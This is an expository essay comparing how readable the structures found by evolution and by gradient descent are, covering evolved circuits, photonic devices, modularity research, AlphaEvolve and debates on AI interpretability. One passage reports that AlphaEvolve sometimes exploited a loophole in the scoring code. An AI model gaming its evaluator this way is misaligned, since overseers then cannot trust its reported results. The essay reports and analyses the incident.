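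Choosing weights by their effect on the image is better than choosing attractive examples. But the evidence is a single skull, which *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* compares with the SGD skull that Kumar and colleagues trained. The paper lists two other problems with this comparison. The networks come from different methods and have different architectures, and the skulls are different images. A fairer test would layerize the new skull network, train a network with the same layout from random weights to draw the same image, and sweep the weights of both.

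The result has more than one possible explanation. NEAT networks may vary smoothly because they are small and grow gradually, and human choice may supply the more meaningful controls. The skull that people bred may also have come from a longer and luckier lineage. This search also had a loose goal, because the models were told to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. That is vaguer than a target image but is more direction than Picbreeder gave its users.

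### Changing the objective under gradient descent

If the objective matters more than the search method, changing the objective should make the internals of gradient-trained networks more orderly. Lehman and Stanley, two of the four people who made the skull comparison, tested this with Sheppard and Albalak, using the loss term that rewards compressible activations.

For each hidden unit, a second network receives the unit's whole picture, compresses it into two numbers, and tries to rebuild the picture from them. It rebuilds smooth, symmetric pictures more accurately than noisy ones. The rebuilding error becomes part of the main network's loss. Sheppard and colleagues first rescale every picture to the same average and spread, so that the main network can't reduce the error just by shrinking its activations. They also train the second network only on the quarter of the pixels that it rebuilds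 best. Otherwise it would gradually learn to rebuild the irregular parts too, and the loss would no longer push the main network to remove them.

Some units in the more regular butterfly networks produced recognisable parts of the image. Gradient descent can therefore find more orderly internal structure for this image when something rewards it.

The success is only partial. The results varied with the random starting weights, and both regularised networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse than the ordinary network did. Sheppard and colleagues note that one of the regularised networks has many redundant units. By Kumar and colleagues' definition, a network that encodes the same regularity many times is fractured, even if each copy is neat. A second version of the method, which compresses a whole layer's response to one pixel, produced fewer obvious duplicates and emphasised the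 butterfly's overall shape.

Networks that learn modular division, the task in their other experiment, often memorise the training examples long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to generalise, compared with 8,000 for the best version of the new method. Part of the gain seems to come from forcing activations into a few dimensions, regardless of what the second network has learned. When Sheppard and colleagues froze the second network at its random starting weights, two of the four versions still generalised, in 33,000 and 41,000 steps, although another succeeded in only one of eight runs.

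Without weight decay, the best version cut the median number of steps from 1.255 million to 11,000, but two of its eight runs never generalised. The step counts also exclude the training of the second network. Faster generalisation is indirect evidence about readability, since a network can learn a rule quickly and still be hard to read.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* found compositional solutions on these images only in networks with certain depths and densities of connections. It did not test convolutional networks or transformers, because it is unclear what a compositional solution would look like in them. The same problem limits every attempt to extend the skull result to large models. Researchers can compare a network trained on the skull with a known tidy one, but nobody has a tidy version of a language model.

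### Evidence from language models

Kumar and colleagues therefore turn to behaviour. In their first example, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as clear evidence that the model used different procedures for adding different kinds of object. GPT-4 got both sums right.

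They found similar failures in GPT-4o in 2025. It could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but could not do the same with words in a sentence. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's. They also cite the studies of Othello and arithmetic in which networks relied on many local rules.

Each of these examples has another explanation. A model with a single, perfect mechanism for adding could still fail on the geese if an earlier step misreads the quantities in that sentence. Replacing words in a sentence, unlike replacing numbers in a list, conflicts with a strong tendency to produce grammatical text. Drawings of human hands are far more common than drawings of ape hands, so the ape request may fail for lack of examples. The tests also used very few prompts, with three attempts at each.

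The argument is also hard to refute by observing a model's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues say that when a newer model stops making a mistake, the fracture may still be there, hidden by better coverage of the data, as in the SGD skull. That is possible, but it means that failures count as evidence for FER while successes don't count against it. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing inside the model. They could find the units that add up pencils and pens, alter them, and see whether the model's sums about chickens and geese change in the same way. If the sums do, the model uses one mechanism for both.

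Even a clear finding of FER in a language model wouldn't show whether evolution would have avoided it, because these models were all trained with gradient descent and nobody has evolved a comparable one from random weights.

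## Evolved and gradient-designed circuits, devices and programs taken apart

Engineers have also used both kinds of search to design circuits, optical devices and programs, and some of these are small enough to take apart. They differ in their substrate as well as in the search that found them, so the table sorts them by both:

| Substrate | Found by evolutionary search | Found by gradient descent |
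|---|---|---|
| Physical matter | Thompson's tone discriminator; dopant networks, as first configured; a spacecraft antenna | Dopant networks, as later configured; photonic devices |
| Discrete parts (logic gates, components, program code) | Adders and multipliers; genetic programs; programs from AlphaEvolve | Logic-gate networks |
| Networks with adjustable connections | Networks evolved with changing goals or costly connections | Ordinary trained networks; networks trained with costly connections |

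Readability should differ between the two columns if the search method determines it, and between the rows if the substrate determines it. Size and task also vary from cell to cell, which confounds the comparison, but in some rows both searches worked on nearly the same material.

### A circuit that depends on its own chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of small cells that a user can configure and connect by loading a string of bits. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, let a genetic algorithm choose the 1,800 bits that control a 10 × 10 corner of cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock or extra components, but Thompson provided neither, even though a signal crosses a cell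 in a few nanoseconds and one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond.

The GA kept 50 candidates. Thompson loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it ten half-second tone bursts, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, had failed. At the start no candidate could do the task. By generation 220 the best one copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 the output was perfect. The run took two to three weeks.

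To find the working parts, Thompson held the outputs of cells constant and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, yet holding it constant badly impaired the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells act on their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

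Later measurements explained much of the rest. Whenever the input voltage is high, every feedback loop in the circuit settles within 20 nanoseconds, and the circuit shows no activity until the input drops. Power consumption fell to its resting level during that time, and a detector for very short pulses found none. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output is correct. The circuit therefore responds to how long the input was high, which is 0.05 milliseconds for the fast tone and 0.5 for the slow one.

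When the input drops, one group of cells starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. Two other groups turn the differences in oscillation into a steady output, and the investigators could simulate this step. The unconnected cells lie next to the wires that carry signals between the groups. Interfering with these cells has much the same effect as changing the delays on those wires, which explains why the cells matter.

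How the first group "remembers" the length of the pulse is unexplained. The best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The investigators also traced the circuit back to its first ancestor that responded to the tones. That ancestor's parent did not respond but had exactly the same logic diagram, so the diagram leaves out whatever does the timing. A probe fitted to the logic states of the cells during a pulse would also miss it, because those states are the same for both tones.

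Even a partial understanding of the circuit let the investigators conclude that it was very unlikely to go wrong after running for a long time, because the whole circuit returns to a fixed state every time the input is high. The short tests during evolution could not have shown this.

This opacity may not come from evolution alone, since circuits that people design can also depend on the particular chip they run on. When Thompson moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the former best candidate lost about 7% of its fitness, and evolution needed 100 more generations to restore perfect performance. The circuit also made mistakes outside the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. For *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter designed a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four supposedly identical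 modern chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Any circuit without a clock is exposed to such differences, and nothing in Thompson's GA selected against depending on them.

Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly. This would change the objective but not the search method.

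### The same silicon configured both ways

Dopant networks come closest to a controlled comparison of gradient descent and evolutionary search in a physical material. A dopant network is a tiny patch of silicon containing randomly placed impurity atoms, with electrodes around its edge. Electrons hop from atom to atom, so the current at one electrode depends in a complicated way on the voltages at the others.

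In 2020 Tao Chen and colleagues made logic gates from a patch about 300 nanometres across with eight electrodes. They used two electrodes as inputs and one as the output, and a GA adjusted the voltages on the other five. It found settings for all the basic gates, including XOR.

Hans-Christian Ruiz Euler and colleagues then replaced the GA with gradient descent. They measured the device's output at many voltages, trained an ordinary neural network to imitate the device, and ran backpropagation through that network to find good control voltages. These voltages also worked on the real device.

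Marcus Boon and colleagues later did without the imitation. They made each control voltage wobble slightly at its own frequency. If voltage Vᵢ wobbles by δ sin(ωᵢt), the output current is approximately

I + Σ (∂I/∂Vᵢ) δ sin(ωᵢt)

so the size of the wobble at frequency ωᵢ, divided by δ, is the derivative for that voltage. One measurement gives all the derivatives at once.

The GA and gradient descent adjust the same five voltages, and neither changes the arrangement of atoms that does the computing. Five numbers are enough to specify a gate, but nobody can say why they produce XOR without knowing where the atoms are. I expect this to hold whichever search found the voltages. One method might still tend to find settings where the effect of changing a single voltage is easier to follow, but nobody seems to have compared them that way.

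### Shapes that steer light

Photonic devices guide light through patterns of material smaller than the light's wavelength. Designers divide the device into thousands of pixels, each of which can be silicon or glass, and use gradient descent to find the pattern. Calculating the gradient by changing one pixel at a time would require one simulation per pixel, so they use the *adjoint method*, which is closely related to backpropagation.

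Let e be the light field at every point. It solves the linear equations Ae = b, where b is the incoming light and A depends on the material pᵢ in each pixel. Let F be the score, such as the amount of light leaving by the right exit. Differentiating the equations with respect to pᵢ gives A(∂e/∂pᵢ) = −(∂A/∂pᵢ)e. If λ is the solution of Aᵀλ = ∂F/∂e, then, leaving aside complex numbers,

∂F/∂pᵢ = −λᵀ(∂A/∂pᵢ)e

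The vector λ does not depend on i, so designers need only one simulation for e and another for λ, which corresponds to sending light backwards from the exit. They can then compute the derivative for every pixel with little extra computation. For a grid of 70 × 70 pixels, the adjoint method takes two simulations, whereas nudging each pixel in turn would take 4,901.

In 2015 Alexander Piggott and colleagues used this approach to make a device 2.8 micrometres square that sends infrared light of two wavelengths, 1,300 and 1,550 nanometres, into different channels. It looks like a slab with irregular holes. Light scatters throughout the device and nearly every part of the pattern affects both channels, so the design cannot be explained by saying which holes direct which wavelength.

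Unlike Thompson's circuit, the device obeys equations that engineers can solve. They can use a simulator to calculate the field at any point and predict what will happen if they fill in a hole, but the simulator doesn't explain what each part does.

Evolutionary search has produced the same combination. In 2006 a NASA spacecraft carried an antenna, made of a few pieces of wire bent at odd angles, that a team at the Ames Research Center had evolved in simulation. Its shape is as hard to justify as the pattern of holes, and its radiation pattern is just as easy to compute. The two devices are probably alike in this way because in both, every part interacts with every other through electromagnetic waves.

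### Adders and multipliers made of gates

Simulated logic gates remove most of these difficulties, because each gate only computes its function. In *The Genetic Algorithm as a Discovery Engine*, Miller, Kalganova and colleagues represented each candidate circuit as a list of gates and their connections, did not allow feedback loops, and asked whether a person could extract design principles from the results.

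Their first example was a one-bit adder. It takes two bits, A and B, and a carry C from the previous column, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. The conventional circuit has five gates. An evolved one had three, if a multiplexer, which passes on one of two inputs depending on a third, counts as one gate. Two XOR gates compute the sum, and the multiplexer computes the carry by passing on A if A and B are equal and C if they are not. This is easy to check, since two 1s always produce a carry, two 0s never do, and a single 1 produces one only if a carry came in.

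Miller and colleagues next evolved a two-bit adder. Five of 20 runs produced correct circuits, and the smallest of these had six gates, arranged as two copies of the three-gate adder with the carry from one feeding the other. This design shows how to add numbers of any length by chaining more copies, which is called the ripple-carry principle. They acknowledge that they already knew the principle, which must have made it easier to recognise.

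Multiplication gave stranger results. A two-bit multiplier takes the numbers A₂A₁ and B₂B₁ and outputs four bits, P₄P₃P₂P₁. Of 1,000 runs, 992 produced correct circuits, and 139 of these had only seven gates, as few as the conventional design. One of them divides the work into two halves that share no gates. Its design amounts to

P₁ = A₁B₁ and P₃ = A₂B₂ AND NOT P₁

P₂ = A₁B₂ XOR A₂B₁ and P₄ = A₁B₂ AND A₂B₁

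where A₁B₁ means A₁ AND B₁. A conventional multiplier computes P₃ by adding a carry to A₂B₂ with an XOR gate. The evolved circuit exploits the fact that this carry is 1 only when all four input bits are 1, that is, when the sum is 3 × 3. In that case P₃ should be 0. A₂B₂ is 1 and A₁B₁ is 1, so "A₂B₂ and not A₁B₁" gives 0. In every other case the formula is also right. The circuit looks odd, but a few minutes of algebra are enough to understand it completely.

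Miller and colleagues evolved three-bit multipliers in runs of about three million generations, and 178 of 550 runs succeeded. Twenty-nine of the resulting circuits had fewer gates than the best conventional design, which has 30. The best one needed 26 after they removed a redundant gate. They could not find repeating modules in it, and so found no rule for building larger multipliers. *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits* (Vassilev, Job and Miller, 2000) later reported a three-bit multiplier with 23 gates and a four-bit one with 57, which is 10.9% fewer than the conventional four-bit design.

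Sharing gates between outputs makes the evolved 26-gate multiplier smaller but harder to read. The conventional multiplier uses the product A₁B₁ only for the lowest output bit, while the evolved circuit also uses it for two other outputs, which makes the three outputs harder to understand separately.

Miller and colleagues also looked for regularities across solutions by counting how often each pattern of two gates feeding a third occurred in the successful two-bit multipliers. The most frequent, two ANDs feeding an XOR, appeared 215 times and is how a person would add two partial products. The pattern behind the trick for P₃, two ANDs feeding an "and not" gate, appeared 94 times in one form and does not occur in the conventional circuit. These two patterns were again the most frequent in the three-bit multipliers. So part of the method carries over to larger circuits, even if no single evolved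 circuit shows it clearly.

### Programs that swell, and programs people recognise

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, is a genetic algorithm whose candidate solutions are programs. It usually stores each program as a tree and recombines two parents by swapping a random branch of one for a random branch of the other. The programs tend to grow longer without getting better, a problem called *bloat*.

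The program x·(x + 1) has five symbols. Adding (x − x)·T doesn't change its answers, whatever the branch T contains, because T is multiplied by zero. If T has 40 symbols, the longer program has 50, and four out of five random swaps fall inside T and change nothing. In the short program, nearly every swap changes the answers. Children of the long program are therefore much more likely to keep working, so selection favours useless code, just as it favours flat peaks.

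William Langdon and Riccardo Poli proposed a different explanation in 1997. For any given behaviour there are many more long programs than short ones, so a search that moves among equally good programs will drift towards longer ones. This is the counting argument used earlier to explain why random networks favour simple functions, but here it favours long-winded ways of computing a function.

Bloat makes an evolved program look harder to read than it is. A simplifier can delete (x − x)·T because the product is zero whatever T is. Thompson's unconnected cells also looked like dead code, but deleting them broke the circuit, because a physical circuit lacks a program's guarantee that a part with no effect on paper has none when it runs. Penalizing length also reduces bloat, but Woolley and Stanley's networks, which became bloated when evolved to match target images, suggest that the choice of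 objective matters too.

Some evolved designs match human ones closely. Koza's group used a GA to evolve analogue filters in a circuit simulator, specifying only which frequencies should pass. One run produced the ladder of coils and capacitors that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. Sekanina (2005) reports that evolution at the transistor level rediscovered the RS circuit, a standard one-bit memory.

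Koza's filters and Thompson's discriminator are both analogue circuits that a GA found by testing how they respond to different frequencies. Koza's simulator contained only idealised components, so a filter could not use stray capacitance or signals leaking between neighbouring components. An engineer can recognise the filter's ladder structure at a glance and knows what each rung does.

### Gates chosen by gradient descent

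A logic gate has no useful derivative because its output jumps between 0 and 1. In 2022, Felix Petersen and colleagues solved this by letting signals take any value between 0 and 1 and replacing each gate with a smooth formula. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, these give 0.18, 0.92 and 0.74.

During training, each unit computes a weighted average of the outputs of all 16 possible two-input gates. A unit that gives AND a weight of 0.5, OR 0.3 and XOR 0.2 outputs 0.51 here. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and after training each unit keeps only its most heavily weighted gate. The result is an ordinary logic circuit of the same general kind that Miller and colleagues evolved.

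In 2025 Pietro Miotti and colleagues at Google used this method to learn the rules of cellular automata, grids in which each cell repeatedly updates itself from its neighbours. For a checkerboard pattern, they could reduce the learned circuit to a handful of gates and follow it step by step. For Conway's Game of Life, gradient descent found a circuit of a few hundred gates that is correct for all 512 arrangements of a cell and its eight neighbours, though the rule fits in one sentence: a cell is alive in the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now, or if it is alive now and exactly two are.

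Reading gate by gate does not work at larger sizes. A 2024 version for recognising small colour photographs has 61 million gates. Although each gate performs a named function, a list of them would explain as little as a list of weights.

In this row, both searches produce circuits that a person can follow at around ten gates but struggles with at 30 or a few hundred. Mutation needed millions of generations to produce circuits of fewer than 30 gates, while gradient descent can train circuits with tens of millions of gates, so most very large unreadable logic circuits will have come from gradient descent.

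### What makes evolved networks modular

Whether the parts of a network do separate jobs depends heavily on the conditions of the search. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum review, describes living things as modular and the products of genetic algorithms as "a mess". Researchers have found at least three changes that make evolved networks more modular without replacing evolution.

In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved circuits while repeatedly changing the goal. In one version, the goal alternated every 20 generations between (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). The circuits became modular under changing goals but not under a fixed one. A circuit with a separate part for each XOR needs to change only how it combines them, while a tangled circuit may need to change everything and falls behind after each switch. Kashtan and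 Alon suggest that the changing goals guide the population to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together.

The effect depends on the setting. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) reports simulations in which alternating the target did not increase modularity for any combination of parameters, even when the changing goal involved only half the genes.

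Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections. Their networks took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and were evolved to detect whether both sides contained one of a set of patterns. The study ran 50 trials per condition, each with a population of 1,000 for 25,000 generations. One condition selected only for performance, and the other also favoured a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, although this penalty affected only a quarter of selection decisions.

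They measured modularity with a score called Q, the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. Suppose a network has two modules, each a triangle of units, joined by one extra connection. Six of its seven connections, or 0.86, lie inside a module. If the connections were placed at random but each unit kept the same number of them, on average half would fall inside a module, so Q is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36.

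| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a unit that perfectly answers each side's question | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" becomes "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The third row is the most relevant to readability. A unit that perfectly detects whether there is a pattern on the left is specialised, and Such and colleagues could not find units of that sort in evolved Atari networks. Evolution can produce specialised units when something rewards sparse wiring.

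To find out why performance alone did not favour modularity, Clune and colleagues ran a separate search for the best network at each combination of modularity and cost. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including non-modular ones, so rewarding only correct answers does not push a search towards modularity. Among the perfect networks with low costs, those with the lowest costs were the most modular. Simply making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not help modularity evolve.

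Clune and colleagues also say, plausibly, that modular networks are easier to understand, but they did not test this. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that connection costs also lead to hierarchy, in which modules combine into larger modules. Without these costs, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

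Penalizing connections can also make networks trained by gradient descent modular. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave the units of a network positions in space and added a term to the training loss that penalized long connections. On tasks with independent parts, the trained networks split into modules that are visible in a drawing of the connections.

The third change is to how mutation works. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared adding a random number to a connection with multiplying the connection by a random number close to 1. They argue that multiplication better resembles how genetic mutations affect how strongly molecules bind.

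Their simplest example has two numbers that must sum to 1. With additive mutations, solutions spread along the whole line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and beyond. With multiplicative mutations, they gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one number is close to zero. This happens because multiplicative mutations change a weak connection only slightly, so it tends to stay weak. In their larger simulations, a typical multiplicative mutation would change a connection of strength 0.01 by about 27%, or 0.0027, while a typical additive mutation would change it by 0.05, enough to move it far from zero.

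Friedlander and colleagues then evolved pairs of matrices whose product had to equal a goal matrix. For a 3 × 3 goal without zeros, the two matrices have 18 entries, and multiplicative mutation found solutions in which six of these were nearly zero, the largest number possible. When the goal consisted of separate blocks, the evolved matrices did too. Additive mutation reached equally good solutions without this structure, except when no entry was allowed to be negative.

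Gradient descent on x₁ and x₂ differs in a similar way from gradient descent on their square roots. The square-root version changes each number in proportion to its current size, and it too put almost everything into one number. How a search scales its steps can therefore matter more than whether it computes a gradient.

### Programs evolved by a language model

Recent systems keep the evolutionary loop but replace random mutation with a language model that edits code. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in late 2023, a model rewrote a short function inside a fixed program, and an evaluator scored each version. FunSearch found a cap set, a collection of grid points with no three on a line, that has 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous best had 496. Its output was a program that constructs the set, and mathematicians could read it. On a related problem, they noticed a symmetry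 in the code and used it to find better solutions.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole programs. It produced a short scoring rule for deciding which machine in a data centre should run a job. Google reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its fleet's computing capacity. Google's engineers also considered a neural network policy trained with deep reinforcement learning, but they preferred the rule, citing its interpretability and ease of debugging.

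AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice (7 × 7 = 49). It evolved a program that used gradient descent to find the coefficients of the new method. A person can read the program and check the method by algebra, but cannot tell from the 48 products why 48 is enough.

In late 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They found that it sometimes exploited a loophole in the scoring code, which a person can catch by reading the program it produced. They also asked it for programs that work for a problem of any size, which leaves less room for a memorised list of numbers.

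AlphaEvolve's code is readable for two reasons. Programming languages let people name things and break a task into functions, and the language model that proposes changes learned from code in which people did so. Koza's programs also consisted of readable symbols, but random swaps gave no reason to expect sensible names or a tidy order. AlphaEvolve is also not a pure example of evolutionary search, because its language model was trained by gradient descent.

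### Substrate or search

Evolution produced both the least readable artefact in the table, Thompson's discriminator, and one of the most readable, the six-gate adder. Both came from GAs with a population of 50. The adder is readable because each gate does exactly what its symbol indicates, whereas the FPGA cells in the discriminator could behave in ways that no diagram shows.

No search on physical matter has produced a device that a person can explain part by part, although engineers can predict how photonic devices and antennas behave. Small circuits and programs made of discrete parts are readable whichever search found them. Penalizing connections makes networks more modular under both evolution and gradient descent. On this evidence, the substrate is the best predictor of readability, followed by size and pressure towards sparse wiring, and then the search method.

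The evidence is biased, because people publish strange artefacts more readily than dull ones, and Thompson's circuit is famous for being strange. The search method also affects which substrates people use. Backpropagation needs equations, so a designer must already have a model of the device, as with light in a photonic chip, or build one, as Ruiz Euler and colleagues did. Such a model makes the finished device predictable. Evolution needs only a score, so it can work directly on unmodelled matter, where the result may depend on effects that nobody has identified.

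## Arguments from evolution to AI systems about whether their workings can be read

Nobody can take a large AI system apart as completely as a six-gate adder, so some people reason about its readability from the way it came to exist. They compare AI training with natural selection, in three steps:

1. Selection that rewards performance, without anyone understanding the result, produces mechanisms that nobody can read.
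2. Gradient descent is selection of that kind.
3. So AI systems trained by gradient descent will be opaque.

Different evidence bears on each step of the argument. Biology and dissected circuits provide tests of the claim about selection. The claim about gradient descent can be tested by comparing the mathematics of the two searches and by training the same network with each method. Research on trained networks tests the conclusion directly, without relying on the comparison with evolution.

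### The argument as its proponents make it

The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that humanity would lose control of superhuman AI. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, one of the book's online supplements, they write that the code engineers can read is only the machinery that grows an AI, while the AI itself is a "mostly-working answer" that a simple optimizer reached by adjusting a hundred billion numbers "by trial and error". *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* says that evolution and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters" until the outward behaviour is right.

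A genetic algorithm relies more on trial and error than gradient descent does, because gradient descent calculates a direction for every weight before changing it. But both methods reward only the network's behaviour, not an orderly internal structure. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* adds that gradient descent tends to adopt whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at that moment.

Others compare language models to plants. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, says that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. The comparison corrects the common assumption that somebody must understand how a language model works. Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* illustrates this assumption with a toaster oven, which most people can't explain but assume somebody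 can. But the plant is a misleading model of training, because a tomato seed contains a genome that selection has already shaped, while a language model starts from random weights.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on evolution alone to argue that AI systems are opaque; their main evidence is the state of interpretability research. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they say that biologists know more about biology than interpretability researchers know about AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly think that everything selection makes is unreadable. They also warn against generic biological analogies. The opacity they describe reflects present knowledge, and they answer "Probably" to whether intelligence is understandable in principle.

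### Living things that people can read

Selection does not always produce unreadable mechanisms. In 2002 Uri Alon's group examined which genes regulate which others in the bacterium *E. coli* and found that a few small wiring patterns occurred much more often than chance would produce. One of them, the feed-forward loop, appeared about 40 times, compared with about seven in randomised networks.

In the common form of this loop, a protein X switches on the gene for a second protein, Y, and the cell makes a third, Z, only when it has both X and enough Y. Once X becomes active, Y builds up as

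Y(t) = Y_max · (1 − 2^(−t/h))

where h is the half-life of Y. Suppose the half-life is 30 minutes and Z needs half the maximum amount of Y. A signal that activates X for ten minutes brings Y to only 21% of its maximum, and the cell never makes Z. A signal that lasts an hour starts Z after 30 minutes. When X switches off, the cell stops making Z at once. The loop therefore ignores brief signals but responds quickly when a signal ends. Alon's group later measured such a delay in the genes that digest the sugar arabinose.

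This is a recoverable algorithm in the demanding sense because it predicts the effect of altering a part. For example, if Z needs only a quarter of the maximum Y, the wait falls to about 12 minutes.

Chris Olah, who pioneered the study of the inner workings of image-recognition networks, thinks that gradient descent, like evolution, is a simple process that creates intricate structure, and that people can study this structure as anatomists study bodies. In 2020 he and his colleagues reported finding units that detect curves in several separately trained image networks, and traced how earlier units combine to form the detectors in one of them.

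A defender of the opacity argument can reply that these are the easy cases. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and understanding one loop does not let a biologist predict what the whole cell will do next. Circuits found by genetic algorithms also vary in readability, since the six-gate adder is easy to explain but Thompson's tone discriminator still isn't fully explained. This evidence supports a weaker premise, that selection for performance does not guarantee readability. Whether a particular system is readable then depends on its size and its substrate. A large language model is far bigger than any circuit that people have fully explained, but unlike Thompson's chip, it does not rely on physical effects missing from its formal description.

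### Full access to the weights

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose criticize the comparison between gradient descent and natural selection. In their essay *AI is easy to control*, they call AI systems "white boxes" because developers can inspect every weight and calculate how to change each one to move behaviour in a desired direction. Nobody can do this with a brain, so parents and teachers have to influence it from outside.

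Soares replied, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Pope answered that Soares had misread the argument he and Belrose made, and that it had almost nothing to do with interpretability. They meant that white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box optimisation does, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works.

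The two-weight network at the start of the comparison shows why someone can have access to a network without understanding it. Backpropagation gave the derivatives −4 and −2, which show how to improve the network but not what either weight is for. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, asks both sides to accept that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations, but that finding a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it output "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work. People who know the Linux code could often explain an odd behaviour in that operating system in minutes.

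White-box access helps researchers read a network because they can record any unit, change it and rerun the same input. This access comes from the network being software, and a network evolved on a computer is just as open to inspection. White-box access therefore gives no reason to expect gradient descent to produce more readable internals than evolutionary search.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, takes the opposite view from Pope and treats backpropagation as a much more efficient way to calculate the update that natural selection makes on average. The mathematics of evolution strategies supports this for small mutations, but biological evolution also works through a genome that must develop into an organism.

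### A small genome and a very large network

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that a brain develops from a genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, and this difference may matter for readability. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. That is far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one, so the genome must contain rules that many connections share. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, over a thousand times the size of the genome.

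Yudkowsky and Soares infer that natural selection favours simple solutions much more sharply than gradient descent does. They use this to argue about honesty and friendship, but it also bears on readability. A small genome favours solutions that encode each regularity once, whereas gradient descent can encode the same regularity many times, which is part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by a fractured representation. On this reasoning, living things are more orderly than trained networks, so arguing from the opacity of living things understates how hard trained networks are to read.

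Their "wild guess" about the language models of 2024 fits this. They picture Llama 3.1 405B as an enormous collection of shallow memorised patterns that overlap and interact, along with some deeper structures. The model has 126 layers with about four successive operations each, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it must output a token. They add that the models of August 2025 seemed less shallow. Researchers have found many local rules in networks trained on Othello and arithmetic, which is better evidence for the same picture, though these findings concern particular tasks.

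The argument is weakest where it assumes that a short description is readable, since the seed lists that specify the evolved Atari networks are short but unreadable. Most artificial evolution also lacks the bottleneck of a small genome, because the usual genetic algorithms and evolution strategies mutate the network's weights directly. HyperNEAT is closer to biology, because its small evolved network acts as a genome for a larger one.

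### Learning within a lifetime

Some critics think the comparison picks the wrong biological process. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes evolution as a search on two levels. The outer level changes the genome slightly once per generation. The inner level is the learning that each brain does during its life, and death erases it except for what culture passes on. Pope assumes two brain updates per second over 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for every step of the outer search. AI developers don't train models with this kind of two-level search, so he compares training with the inner level.

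Byrnes made a similar case in 2021, comparing the genome to the code that a machine-learning researcher writes and the adult brain to the trained model. This fits the distinction Yudkowsky and Soares draw between the readable training code and the AI that it grows.

Pope's essay is about how suddenly AI will become capable and whether it will share human values, which are separate questions from readability. But if he is right about the analogy, the relevant evidence comes from neuroscience rather than bacterial genes. That evidence is mixed. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at one particular angle, and some in the hippocampus respond when an animal is in one particular place, but nobody can trace a decision through a whole human brain. This is partly because experimenters cannot record every neuron, even in a mouse, whereas AI researchers can record every unit in an artificial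 network.

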